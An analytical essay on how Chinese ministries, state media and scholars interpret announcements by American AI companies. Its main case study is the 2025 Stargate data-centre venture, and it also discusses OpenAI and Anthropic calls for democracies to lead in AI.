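# How Chinese officials, state media and scholars interpret announcements by American AI companies

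## Who speaks in China about American AI companies, and the ways a company statement can be read

Chinese ministries, newspapers and scholars regularly comment on announcements by American artificial intelligence (AI) companies. The announcements discussed here are data-centre investments, policy papers calling for democracies to lead in AI, bans on Chinese users, accusations that Chinese firms copied American models, and appeals to slow AI development.

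In the United States, the most capable models come from private firms known as frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Chinese officials who want to know what the US government intends to do with AI therefore have to rely partly on what chief executives say. Those executives answer to investors, compete for federal contracts and lobby legislators, so it is often unclear whose intentions their statements reflect.

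Chinese officials interpret American companies' announcements in light of their own experience with technology companies. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a crackdown between 2020 and 2022 in which regulators fined the e-commerce group Alibaba $2.8 billion and state entities took board seats at some technology firms. In 2023 the search company Baidu and others quietly lobbied for changes to the strict rules on generative AI that China's internet regulator had drafted, and the final version was softer. An official who lived through both episodes has seen companies take orders from the government and bargain with it, and would not find it strange for an American company to do either.

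### Five readings of one sentence

The head of a frontier lab might plausibly say, "America must stay ahead of China in AI." This hypothetical statement can be read in at least five ways.

On the government-intent reading, the sentence is evidence of what the US government wants or plans. A Chinese official who reads it this way assumes that the executive has talked to US officials and is passing on their thinking, perhaps at their request. The Chinese official will then expect policy to move the same way soon, for example through defence contracts for the labs or tighter limits on chip exports, and will think it sensible to prepare at once because someone in Washington has already decided.

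An official may read the sentence as lobbying, an attempt to change US policy, which implies that the policy is still open. The official would then expect the company to request something, such as permits for power plants, lighter regulation, a subsidy or a restriction that hurts a competitor, and would expect other companies to ask for the opposite. The official cannot tell from the sentence alone what the company wants, since a chip maker can argue that America stays ahead by selling to everyone and a lab can argue that it stays ahead by selling nothing to China. On this reading, the official has reason to wait and see which companies win.

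Many Americans also read their own companies' statements this way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who observes that many prominent promoters of the "race" with China stand to gain investment and permissive rules from it. But politicians use the same language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Senator Ted Cruz, who contrasted out-innovating China with placing the burden of "European-style regulations" on AI developers, and a House Republican who told a hearing that the country was in an arms race. A reader abroad therefore cannot tell from the wording alone whether a company is lobbying the government or repeating what officials say.

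Third, the official may read the sentence as commercial posturing, meant to attract customers or investors or to raise the company's valuation. On this reading, the company mentions the rivalry with China to make itself sound important and its product urgent. The official then expects a funding round or a product launch and no particular change in policy. He might also expect the same executive to drop the line when speaking to buyers in countries that trade heavily with China.

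In the fusion reading, the company and the US government are one bloc, so it matters little which of them is speaking. An official who holds this view expects the two to act together and sees no use in courting the company separately. The official also regards a Chinese reply to the chief executive as a reply to the US government.

In the instrument reading, the US government can command the company, whatever the company says it wants. An executive's statement therefore matters much less than Washington's legal powers over the company and its contracts with it. Even a promise to keep serving Chinese customers would be only as reliable as the government's willingness to let the company keep it.

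Several of these readings can be true at once. A statement can be both lobbying and commercial posturing, since a favourable rule raises a company's value and a high valuation gives its lobbyists more influence. Reading a statement as government intent conflicts with reading it as lobbying only where both readings concern the same point of policy. For example, Washington may have settled on the aim of leading in AI while the means remain in dispute. Lobbying can also succeed, so an official who correctly read a statement as lobbying in January could find that its proposal is government policy by June.

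The fusion reading is harder to combine with the others, because lobbying and command both require a company and a government that want different things. An open quarrel between the two is therefore evidence against fusion. The instrument reading predicts that the government will win such a quarrel.

Chinese commentators combine the lobbying and posturing readings with the instrument reading. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, which surveyed official, semi-official and social media in 2026, found writers who argued that American firms stress national security to gain market position, favourable regulation and government partnerships. These writers went on to argue that such talk strengthens the state's claim to control the technology.

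### Ministries and the party press

The weight of such an interpretation depends on who publishes it. A text's authority level is how closely a reader can tie it to the Chinese leadership, and American analysts have worked out fairly detailed rules for judging it. The standard account is *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013), by Paul Godwin and Alice Miller, a former China analyst at the CIA. It ranks Chinese statements by the rank of their issuer, in three parallel columns: remarks by leaders, official protests, and commentary in People's Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee.

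An answer at a press briefing is the lowest-ranking form of comment from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A statement by the ministry's spokesman ranks higher, a statement in the ministry's own name ranks above that, and a statement by the Chinese government ranks highest. Godwin and Miller use the border crisis with Vietnam to show that a higher-ranking statement signals a more serious warning. Chinese protests began with regional officials in July 1978 and rose level by level to a government statement on 17 February 1979, the day Chinese troops attacked.

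They built this tool to detect coming wars, and their list of threatening phrases is of little use when the subject is a chief executive's speech. The ranking applies better. Most ministry remarks about an American company are likely to be answers to a journalist's question. Such answers are the lowest level of official statement, and they put a position on record for foreign and domestic readers. Unlike a scholar's opinion, they still commit the ministry. The ranking has no separate column for the Ministry of Commerce, but by the same logic a formal announcement in that ministry's name outranks a spokesperson's answer.

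An authoritative statement may still come from a ministry with limited say over AI. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the US–China summit of May 2026, explains that the foreign ministry handles AI diplomacy and the commerce ministry handles export controls. Binding rules for AI come mainly from the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, coordinates policy across government. Sheehan also finds that the people best placed to talk to Americans often have little power, while those with power have little experience with foreigners. A foreign ministry answer is therefore good evidence of China's declared position, but weaker evidence of how the planning agency or the Cyberspace Administration assesses an American lab.

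Party officials read People's Daily for guidance. Its editorials (社论) carry the Central Committee's authority, as do its "commentator articles" (本报评论员文章), which rank below editorials. An article under a professor's byline doesn't carry that authority, even if it appears on the same page.

Commentaries under pen names that sound like the institutions behind them fall between the two. For example, "Zhong Sheng" (钟声), a homophone for "voice of China", is used for commentaries on foreign affairs. The China Media Project, a research group, published a list of these names in October 2025. The list includes "Wang Xingping" for the Cyberspace Administration, so an article on American AI under that name would deserve more attention than most.

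Scholars disagree about how much authority the pen-name commentaries carry. *The Chinese Communist Party's Use of Homophonous Pen Names* (Gitter and Fang, 2018) concludes that they represent the views of the organ behind them. The political scientist Michael Swaine first called Zhong Sheng "quasi-authoritative" but later reclassified it as a more prominent kind of non-authoritative source, according to The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017). Both sides rank the pen names below the paper's own editorials. Some of the commentaries are also meant to have an effect abroad. The Lowy Institute's *Behind Zhong Sheng pseudonym* found that the 2025 commentaries on tariffs cited American experts partly to influence debate inside the United States.

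Xinhua, the news agency of the State Council (China's cabinet), supplies copy to newspapers across the country and to readers abroad. It is official because the state owns it, but its commentary usually ranks low in authority. Godwin and Miller count a Xinhua text as authoritative only when the agency transmits it as an "authorized" statement. Censors sometimes order other outlets to print only Xinhua's copy on a sensitive subject, so the same story in ten newspapers may come from a single source. The China Project cites one reported order of this kind, on US–China relations, from January 2017.

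### Specialist, foreign-language and popular papers

Science and Technology Daily is the newspaper of the Ministry of Science and Technology, and its readers are mostly researchers and the officials who manage them. China Daily belongs to the party's propaganda apparatus and publishes in English, chiefly for foreigners. Miller's principle is that a newspaper takes its rank from its sponsor, so an unsigned editorial in either paper has some official standing, though at least a step below one in People's Daily. A signed column represents its author's view. In China Daily it also shows which argument the editors want foreigners to hear, which may differ from what officials tell one another.

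Foreign journalists quote Global Times more readily than any of these, and with less justification. It is a mass-market subsidiary of People's Daily. Its Chinese edition, Huanqiu Shibao (环球时报, website Huanqiu), has a large and patriotic domestic readership, while its English edition is written for foreigners. In *Chinese Leadership and Elite Responses to the U.S. Pacific Pivot*, Swaine reports Miller's judgement that nothing in Global Times is authoritative in any meaningful sense, because it is a commercial publication and does not represent People's Daily.

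That seems right about commitment, but the paper still has some value as evidence. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that quick, non-authoritative commentary reveals domestic pressure that the government has chosen to allow, and marks the bounds of acceptable debate. Containment (遏制) is the official Chinese term for US efforts to hold back China's development. If a Global Times editorial accuses an American lab of serving containment, it shows that the accusation is allowed in print, but not that any ministry agrees with it.

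RAND's *The Signal and the Noise* (2021) uses an example to show how to discount such a text. Hu Xijin, then editor of Global Times, had written that Chinese missiles would probably strike Australian soil if Australian troops fought in the Taiwan Strait. RAND checked the threat against five factors: the strategic context, the content, the intended audience, the speaker's authority, and whether other official voices repeated it. Hu had written in English, Chinese-language state media had not widely repeated the threat, and the defence ministry had criticised Australia without threatening it. RAND concluded that the government was not making a serious threat. The questions about audience and repetition apply equally well to commentary on a technology company.

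They also guard against giving too much weight to the most numerous sources. When Swaine studied Chinese reactions to the Obama administration's "pivot" to Asia, he found about a hundred non-authoritative items in party, military and government media, but only a handful of authoritative or quasi-authoritative ones. The ministries were restrained, at times conciliatory, and the commentators were much harsher. A company's policy paper will probably draw even fewer authoritative responses than this major shift in US military and diplomatic policy did, and most of the available commentary will be low-ranking and heated.

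Analysts devised this method long ago, and China's media have changed a great deal since, but Miller argued in the China Leadership Monitor in 2018 that its premises still hold. In February 2026, Czin and Matthias's *Occidental Fall* still sorted sources into authoritative, semi-authoritative and non-authoritative. A source's rank shows whom a text commits, but not whether its author believes it, which is harder to determine.

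### Scholars and semi-official outlets

Much of the detailed Chinese writing on American AI companies comes from scholars, whose employers vary considerably. *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a 2024 study by the German China research institute MERICS, divides think tanks by their ties to the state. Official think tanks are units of party or government bodies. One is the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which Czin and Matthias describe as the in-house think tank of the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service. Semi-official think tanks have a public parent institution and more freedom to choose their research. MERICS puts the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a very large research body under the State Council, in this group.

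Party committees supervise the scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing and Fudan University in Shanghai, both of which are public. These scholars write for other academics, for officials and often for the foreign press.

An article signed by any of these people does not commit the government. Their employers give them access to leaders, but the most valuable part of that access is not public. Leaders can request reports from think tanks and write comments on them, a practice called *pishi* (批示), and MERICS notes that candid discussion inside official institutes may reach only an elite. A CICIR researcher's published essay on OpenAI therefore shows what the institute was willing to let outsiders read. Its internal assessment might be the same or more measured.

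Foreign analysts disagree about how to regard such experts. *Think Tanks in China's Foreign Policymaking* (2025) calls many apparently non-governmental foreign-policy organisations "white glove" institutions, meaning fronts for the party-state. Mokry (2025), in *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?*, finds that experts are neither fully aligned with the state nor independent of it. Their influence depends on how close they are to the party-state and on whether the leadership signals that it wants advice. According to Mokry, think tanks gained money and status from 2015, while demand for university scholars fell after 2016.

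AI regulation offers one case that supports Mokry. Singer and Sheehan report that when the Cyberspace Administration published strict draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, Chinese scholars held roundtables and published specific objections, many of which the regulators adopted in the final text in July. The regulators were anxious to catch up with ChatGPT at the time, so they had reason to listen. It is much less certain that anyone in government listens as closely to a professor's view of what an American chief executive meant.

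Scholars also depart from the official line, and it is hard to tell why. MERICS gives the examples of Zhou Bo of Tsinghua and Feng Yujun, then at Fudan, whose positions on Russia's war in Ukraine seemed to differ from Beijing's. It suggests that they may have been courageous, or that the authorities may have tolerated their dissent because it was useful, or even arranged it. MERICS advises asking where the piece appeared, since an article in a foreign newspaper is more likely to be deliberate messaging than one in a Chinese journal.

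Two other outlets publish much of this argument at length. Guancha (观察者网) is a privately backed, nationalist news and commentary site in Shanghai with a broad educated readership. Wenhua Zongheng (文化纵横), which the editor Yang Ping founded in 2008, publishes political and cultural essays mainly for intellectuals. Godwin and Miller's ranking includes neither, and the term "semi-official" fits them only loosely. They operate within the censors' limits and sometimes close to official thinking, but a signed essay in either represents only its author's views. Professors at state universities write for both, so an author's job is usually a better guide to their closeness to government than the publication is.

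## Whether Stargate was read as a government programme or a private venture

President Donald Trump announced Stargate on 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office. The new company would build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. Three executives stood with him at the White House: Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Son said the venture would begin spending $100 billion immediately and aimed to reach $500 billion within four years.

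The Stargate announcement is a good test of the view that American AI companies' announcements reflect government intent, because a president presented a project that companies would pay for. Chinese writers disagreed about how much of it to treat as American policy, sometimes within the same newspaper group on the same day.

### The money and the government's offer

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) names four initial investors: SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology fund. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, and Masayoshi Son became chairman. The statement mentions no federal money, and Trump offered none when he announced the venture. A Japanese chairman and an Abu Dhabi investor would also be unlikely in a US government programme.

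The companies did claim a public purpose for Stargate, however. In their statement, they promised that it would secure American leadership in AI and give the United States and its allies a "strategic capability" for their national security. A Chinese reader could therefore see Stargate as part of a national strategy based on the companies' own description.

Trump offered help with electricity and permits. In his *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), he promised emergency declarations so that the companies could generate their own power beside the data centres. *The Stargate Project* (Nusca, 2025), a Fortune newsletter, reported that he would also issue executive orders on energy. The day before his remarks, he had revoked President Biden's October 2023 order aimed at reducing the risks of AI.

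In January 2025, in his last week in office, Biden signed an order to lease Defense and Energy department sites to AI companies for very large data centres, according to Just Security's *What Just Happened*. Chuang writes in *Trump 2.0 charts new course for US AI policy* that Trump left this infrastructure order in force.

Remarks at the White House ceremony support reading Stargate as either a government programme or a private venture. Son told Trump that the investors would not have gone ahead if he had lost the election, and Altman said that they could not do it without him. But Ellison said that the first data centres were already being built in Texas, with ten buildings under way and ten more to follow. The ceremony took place on Trump's first full day in office, so construction must have begun under Biden. Trump also said that he had told some investors to announce their plans themselves,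 and that he preferred to appear with the ones he knew and respected. By that account, the ceremony was a favour to the companies and good publicity for the president.

Journalists outside China were also confused about whether Stargate was public or private. Shrivell, in *US President announces $US500b for AI infrastructure project 'Stargate' with tech companies*, told Australian readers that Stargate was one of the biggest US government investments in history, then called it a private-sector investment a paragraph later. Government Technology's *Trump Announces Billion-Dollar Strategic AI Investment* (2025) used the phrase "private-sector venture" in its first sentence, but its headline mentioned only Trump. Some of the Chinese wording that follows may be similar shorthand.

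### The case for government intent

Global Times' *US' $500 billion AI infrastructure investment to intensify global competition*, published in the newspaper's English edition on 23 January 2025, made the fullest early argument that Stargate reflected the US government's intent. Its main source was Tian Feng, the former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company.

The article opens with Trump announcing a $500 billion investment and only later explains, citing CNN, that three companies would put up the money. It then notes that Trump revoked Biden's order on AI risks on Monday and presented Stargate's data centres on Tuesday. Unnamed analysts concluded that the administration had made AI a priority and was determined to extend the American lead across the whole industry chain.

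According to Tian, Washington knew that China was catching up faster and meant to use the next three to five years to dominate the world market and widen the gap. Tian therefore saw one "ultimate purpose" of the investment as speeding up the global expansion of American AI and gaining monopolistic influence over technical standards. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, inferred that the new administration might well continue to restrict Chinese AI companies.

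The sequence of events shows that AI is a government priority. The administration removed rules one day and promised emergency powers for data centres the next, and Trump named China as a competitor while presenting Stargate. But this does not establish that the government conceived the project or directs it. The administration would have taken the same two steps if companies had devised the plan themselves and found a president willing to help.

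Tian's account of the motive is less well supported. The article cites no official or document for the three-to-five-year window. Trump spoke of keeping the technology in the United States, and OpenAI said in its statement that it would build there, but neither mentioned technical standards or sales abroad. A company that plans to spend $500 billion on computing will probably want foreign customers, but for ordinary commercial reasons that would apply under any president.

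Still, Tian was right about where policy was heading. In July 2025 Trump signed an order to promote exports of complete packages of American AI technology (Cai and Wang, 2026, *从技术到权力*, "From technology to power"). An official who had followed Tian's advice in January would have been prepared for it. But Stargate was weak evidence for Tian's forecast, and there was better evidence for Wang's forecast. The Global Times article notes that the Biden administration had reportedly issued a new rule to keep advanced chips out of China only a week before the Stargate announcement.

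Neither analyst's employment ties these views closely to the leadership. Tian came from industry, and Wang's academy belongs to the city of Beijing.

### Doubts in the same press

Xinhua's *Trump announces $500b AI infrastructure investment in US* (2025) reported on the morning of 22 January that the president had announced an investment "from OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle". The report gives the two sums and doesn't comment on anyone's motives. Chinese readers, including the editors who later described the $500 billion as Washington's, had access to this more accurate account from the start.

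Huanqiu, the Chinese edition of Global Times, covered the doubts about the plan in much more depth than the English edition did. Ni Hao's *松绑人工智能监管,面临多个现实挑战,特朗普公布5000亿美元AI投资计划* (2025) appeared within hours of the interview with Tian. It opens by reporting that American media doubted the plan because of unsettled policy, uncertain funding and the record of earlier projects of this kind.

Ni cited a Bloomberg report that SoftBank held 3.8 trillion yen (roughly $24 billion) in cash and equivalents at the end of September. Son had promised in December to invest $100 billion in the United States. A Japanese fund manager warned that investors might demand a higher return on SoftBank's bonds.

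For an earlier example, Ni cited a CNN report about Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. In 2017 Trump and Foxconn jointly announced a $10 billion factory in Wisconsin that would employ 13,000 people. By 2021 the company had reduced its commitment to $672 million and fewer than 1,500 jobs. More broadly, CNN reported that American presidents often announce large investments together with companies, with mixed results. This weakens the first step of the Global Times argument, because a president's presence at such an event is fairly routine and does not make the investment a state programme.

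Ni also traced the project's history. OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a data centre called Stargate by March 2024, when the technology site The Information first reported it. That autumn OpenAI wrote to Biden's Commerce Department that slow permits could delay construction. So the company wanted the data centres and the permits before Trump won the election, which fits the lobbying reading better than the government-intent reading. According to Nusca, OpenAI also increased its lobbying spending sevenfold in 2024, to $1.76 million.

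The only Chinese analyst in Ni's article leaned the other way. Chen Xing of Caitong Securities, a brokerage, had written that the technology policies of Trump's first term went well beyond his campaign promises and followed a regular order. Trump first built up the industry at home, then imposed sanctions abroad, and then turned to particular sectors. If the pattern held, new restrictions on China would follow Stargate, regardless of who was paying for the buildings. Chen's argument is more careful than Tian's because it rests on what Trump had done before.

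On 24 January, China Daily's *Musk causes stir over AI project in US* (Heng and Shao, 2025) reported a quarrel that Elon Musk had started on his social media platform. Musk wrote that Stargate's backers did not have the money and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. The article added figures from The Wall Street Journal: OpenAI had raised nearly $7 billion in October and was losing money, Oracle had about $11 billion in cash and securities but larger debts, and SoftBank had about $30 billion in cash. These sums total less than half of the project's first $100 billion.

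Musk was a competitor who had founded his own AI company, xAI, and was suing OpenAI. Altman replied that what was good for the country was not always best for Musk's companies. But Musk also led Trump's new Department of Government Efficiency, which is why, according to the article, his comments were noteworthy. A member of the president's circle would probably not have mocked the finances of a real federal programme two days into the term. The White House press secretary responded that Americans should take the word of Trump and the chief executives.

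According to the same article, Oracle's shares rose 6.8 per cent and Microsoft's 4.1 per cent on the day after the ceremony. One would expect such rises on the commercial-posturing reading, but also if investors simply believed in the project. Liu Liang, an economist at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences quoted at the end of the article, discussed only the scope for cooperation between the two countries.

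Doubts about the money don't by themselves settle whether Stargate was a government programme or a private venture, since both governments and companies announce projects they cannot afford. It matters more who would have to cover a shortfall. In a state programme, the administration would ask Congress for funds or find them elsewhere in the budget, while a private venture would have to persuade lenders and customers. None of the Chinese articles from January discussed who would cover a shortfall.

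### Silence from the ministries

No ministry commented in the days after the announcement. Reporters did not bring up Stargate at the foreign ministry's regular press conferences on 22, 23, 24 or 27 January 2025, the last before an eight-day break for the Spring Festival. No one mentioned it at the commerce ministry's regular press conference on 23 January either.

Reporters asked both ministries about Trump's threatened tariffs and about TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. One question to the foreign ministry concerned Ellison, as a possible buyer of TikTok. No one asked about Stargate, so we can infer little about the ministries' views from their silence. A search of People's Daily also found no comment on Stargate, though it could easily have missed a short item.

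In March 2026, answering a question about AI-powered cyber tools, China's Foreign Ministry accused the US government of asking major companies to serve its political and military aims directly. It is unclear whether the ministry would have described Stargate in the same terms fourteen months earlier, when the project was announced.

All the Chinese interpretation of Stargate discussed here therefore comes from journalists, analysts and scholars, some of them at institutions close to the government.

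### After DeepSeek

In late January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a model that had cost very little to train. Early in February, Huanqiu returned to Stargate with an opinion piece, *美国能否打开"星际之门"存在变数* ("Whether the US can open the 'Stargate' is uncertain") (Zhu, 2025). Zhu Shuai signed it only as a "science and technology worker", so it cannot be tied to any institution.

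Zhu observed that DeepSeek's success had suddenly cooled discussion of Stargate, but still saw government intent behind the project. Zhu called it Washington's $500 billion gamble and a major strategic move by the United States. Zhu also predicted tighter export controls on chips and other key technology, and said the final aim was control over AI governance and standards, much as Tian had.

Stargate was read as a government programme partly because some Chinese accounts named the United States or Trump, rather than the companies, as the one acting. Ellison had said that the companies were putting up buildings of half a million square feet each, and he hoped for twenty. In Zhu's article, the United States hopes to build twenty such data centres. In a digest, Peking University's IISS, an international relations institute, summarised a British think tank's report on Stargate by writing that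 Trump would invest $500 billion. Readers of these accounts would have had trouble telling that the money was private.

Zhu did name the companies, however, and accurately described the government's part as emergency declarations and the removal of Biden's order. Expectations of success had fallen since January. In Zhu's view, DeepSeek had shown that no single country or company could decide how AI developed, and Musk's remarks had put the funding in doubt. Zhu thus saw government intent behind Stargate but doubted that it would succeed. An official who agreed would still expect export controls, but would worry less about the data centres.

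The strongest version of the government reading came in April, from researchers much closer to the state. Li and Yang work at the science policy institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *美国"星际之门项目"对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示* ("Challenges and lessons of the US 'Stargate Project' for China's AI development"; Li and Yang, 2025) came out of a project on national science planning that the Ministry of Science and Technology had commissioned.

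Li and Yang correctly state that Oracle, OpenAI and SoftBank would fund the data centres. But they also describe Stargate as a long-term strategic plan that integrates government, companies and research institutes, and they attribute policies to it that only a state could carry out. They say the plan includes multi-year government contracts for companies, equal ranking for AI and defence projects, a body to audit the funds, the drafting of ethical rules, and a limit on the board seats that foreign investors may hold in key companies. None of this appears in OpenAI's statement or Trump's announcement, and the limit on foreign board members is hard to reconcile with Son's position as chairman.

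Two of these features do match another American document. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme to develop highly capable AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The commission wanted the programme to have multi-year contracting authority and a top defence-priority rating. Li and Yang may have conflated this proposal for a state programme with Stargate, the private venture announced two months later.

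An official who relied on the paper would have wrongly believed that Washington had already committed defence-level resources to OpenAI's data centres, and might have advised a Chinese response on the same scale. The authors themselves call for clearer national goals, a larger share of the state budget for AI research and the pooling of resources across government, companies and universities. Beijing was already setting up a national AI fund, as Global Times had mentioned in January. An American state programme is a better argument for such spending than a private venture with uncertain finances, so the authors may have been less inclined to question whether Stargate was one.

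### A security think tank's commercial reading

A month later Huanqiu published an almost opposite interpretation, *"星际之门"困局需合作才能解* ("Stargate's predicament can only be solved through cooperation") (Li, 2025). Li Zheng signed it as deputy director of the Institute of American Studies at CICIR, the Ministry of State Security's think tank.

Li Zheng describes Stargate as a project that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank were promoting together and that Trump had "endorsed" (背书), which implies that it belonged to the companies. Li writes that by May investment was far behind expectations because the venture was having trouble raising money, and that the government was partly to blame.

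The article argues that Trump's tariffs harmed Stargate in three ways. First, they raised building costs. Li Zheng puts the increase for data centres at 5 to 15 per cent, mostly from steel and aluminium, but gives no source. Washington had exempted some semiconductors, but tariffs on network equipment and cooling systems still strained the budget. Second, the threat of further tariffs made interest rates and exchange rates hard to predict, so companies hesitated to commit. Third, other countries might retaliate against American technology and digital services, which would reduce Stargate's potential income abroad.

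That third step depends on a contrast with the Manhattan Project, to which some commentators had compared Stargate. Unlike the bomb project, Stargate had to keep earning revenue in the market, and it was so large that it needed foreign customers. Li Zheng adds that scale brings a lasting lead in nuclear or space technology, where the goals and technical routes are clear, but that AI methods had changed several times within a few years and DeepSeek had found a cheaper one.

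If Stargate had been a state programme, the administration could have absorbed the higher costs caused by tariffs or exempted all the materials from them. Instead, the companies had to deal with tariffs imposed by their own government and look for money elsewhere. OpenAI had begun to plan sites outside the United States. The company presented this as support for "democratic AI", but Li Zheng interpreted it as a retreat to conventional international cooperation.

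The article calls for some caution because its conclusion, that tariffs hurt the country that imposes them and that cooperation is the only remedy, was also Beijing's public position in the trade dispute. But a writer who wanted only to criticise Washington could as easily have presented Stargate as a weapon of the American state, as others had done, whereas Li Zheng chose an argument that depends on the companies and the government having separate interests.

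### The stalled start

Ni Hao returned to the subject in July, just before the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan. *"星际之门"还未开启,美国又放"大招"* ("'Stargate' has not opened yet, and the US makes another big move") (Ni, 2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that SoftBank and OpenAI had not completed a deal for a single site in six months, disagreed about locations, and had reduced their goal for the end of the year to one small data centre. Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, had told investors in June that Stargate was "not formed yet".

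OpenAI in effect replied on the same day by announcing an agreement with Oracle for a further 4.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and predicting that Stargate would exceed its original commitment. The announcement gave no completion date or locations. Ni also cited warnings that the largest American grid operator had run out of spare capacity in the region with the most data centres, so new buildings might have no power.

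These reports can largely be reconciled because they describe different parts of Stargate. Ellison's buildings in Texas had been under construction since before the ceremony, while the Journal was describing the joint venture between SoftBank and OpenAI. Someone who counted only that venture in July 2025 would conclude that Stargate barely existed, but including every data centre that OpenAI places under the name would add work under way and a large new contract.

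Ni's headline presents Stargate and the Action Plan as successive moves by the United States, but the article describes companies quarrelling over sites and a government drafting orders to federal agencies. The government could publish its plan on schedule, but in six months it had not got SoftBank and OpenAI to agree, and perhaps could not.

### How scholars described it later

Reports of the stall had little effect on academic writing. In September 2025, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy called Stargate the administration's own programme and a "large-scale national initiative" (Xiao, 2025). Xiao wrote the article, *Behind America's New AI Policy*, in English for the website China-US Focus.

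Xiao writes that Stargate "immediately secured" $500 billion in commitments from private companies. This overstates the announcement, which promised $100 billion at first and gave the rest as a goal. Xiao does describe the money as private, and lists Stargate beside separate pledges by Meta and Microsoft as examples of a strategy that combines state-led industrial policy with private investment. That description had some merit by the time Xiao wrote, since the administration had spent months soliciting such pledges and simplifying the rules for data centres.

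A month later, Lu and Cai (2025) of Tongji University in Shanghai published *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* ("A new stage of the China–US AI contest under Trump 2.0"), which compares the AI policies of three American administrations in a table. The table lists building Stargate as a strategic priority of Trump's second term, alongside "America First" and stronger competition with China. The paper does not discuss who owns Stargate.

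Their main text is more cautious than the table. They argue that the Trump administration could not turn its high-profile language on AI directly into policy. They also attribute deregulation partly to the government's reluctance to burden companies that had invested enormous sums with no certain return. If that is correct, the companies' investments influenced government policy as well as being influenced by it.

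By 2026 scholars had more federal action to cite. In an article on Fudan University's website, Cai and Wang acknowledge that technology companies are the main participants in Stargate, and they take Trump's enthusiasm as a sign of how much he wanted the infrastructure. They then list what his administration had done for data centres in general. In July 2025 it ordered federal agencies to speed up permits and encouraged building on polluted industrial land. In April 2026 Trump called for federal support for power infrastructure in a presidential memorandum under the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industrial supply.

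These measures make the government's contribution larger than it was on the day of the announcement. But Cai and Wang also write that the state and the companies invest jointly in Stargate and share the risk and the returns, which their own example does not support. In that example, the companies put in $500 billion, while the government eases land approval, secures energy, and provides diplomatic support and protective policies. If the data centres lose money, SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and their lenders bear the loss, unless Washington decides to rescue them.

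Cai and Wang treat the $500 billion as money the companies are putting in, and their sources on the project itself date from January 2025. They do not examine how much anyone had spent or built. Construction had spread beyond Texas by May 2026, when Fortune reported in a headline that building had begun on a giant OpenAI and Oracle data centre in a Michigan farm town, weeks after the town voted the plans down. The companies were going ahead, but a single site is little evidence of their progress towards $500 billion.

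### What writers credited to the state and to the firms

Chinese writers mostly said that the firms were providing the money, choosing the sites and running the data centres. Even Xiao, who called Stargate a national initiative, described it this way. Li and Yang differed by adding government contracts and audits, and Cai and Wang by describing the investment as joint. Writers credited the state with declaring emergencies, removing Biden's order and, later, speeding up permits and helping with energy. These attributions are largely accurate.

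Chinese commentators disagreed about Stargate's purpose. Tian, Zhu, and Li and Yang thought Washington aimed to keep China behind and saw the companies' data centres as the means. Li Zheng attributed the plan to the companies and said Trump had only endorsed it. Trump did say that he wanted the technology kept in America and out of competitors' hands, so staying ahead was government policy. But OpenAI had been planning Stargate since at least March 2024 and had asked Biden's officials for faster permits. Its statement about American leadership supported that request as well as Trump's policy.

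## Calls for democracies to lead in AI, read as lobbying

The Stargate announcement mentioned American leadership only in passing. Between July 2024 and May 2026, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic argued at much greater length that democracies must lead in AI, usually with requests to the US government. Chinese ministries said almost nothing about these texts. The state newspaper that examined one of them most closely called it a lobbying document. Good evidence supports that description, but less supports the newspaper's account of why the company wrote the document.

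### What the companies asked for

Sam Altman published an essay in The Washington Post in July 2024 about who would control AI. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, reports that Altman saw only two possible futures, one led by the United States and its allies and the other by authoritarian governments. Altman feared that such governments would use AI to keep themselves in power, build cyberweapons and force companies to hand over users' data. He wanted an American-led coalition, with tighter security at AI companies, far more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms. He told Axios that he did not see "the level of seriousness that this warrants" in Washington (*Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024).

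Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a coalition of democracies that October in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he called the plan an "entente" and credited it to a draft from RAND. The allies would develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to key chips. In passages quoted in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, the coalition would then use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy, leaving its worst adversaries isolated. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the plan would harm American national security.

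OpenAI's requests became much more detailed in March 2025, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was collecting ideas for an AI Action Plan. In a fifteen-page submission, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, asked for federal protection from state AI laws, noting that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year. He also asked the government to defend the companies' right to train models on copyrighted works, and warned that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use such data and American ones could not.

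Lehane wanted the government to support data centres with tax credits, loans, faster permits and promises to buy computing power. He suggested using the Defense Production Act to move gas turbines and transformers to the front of manufacturers' queues. He also complained that federal security approval for AI products took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the commercial sector.

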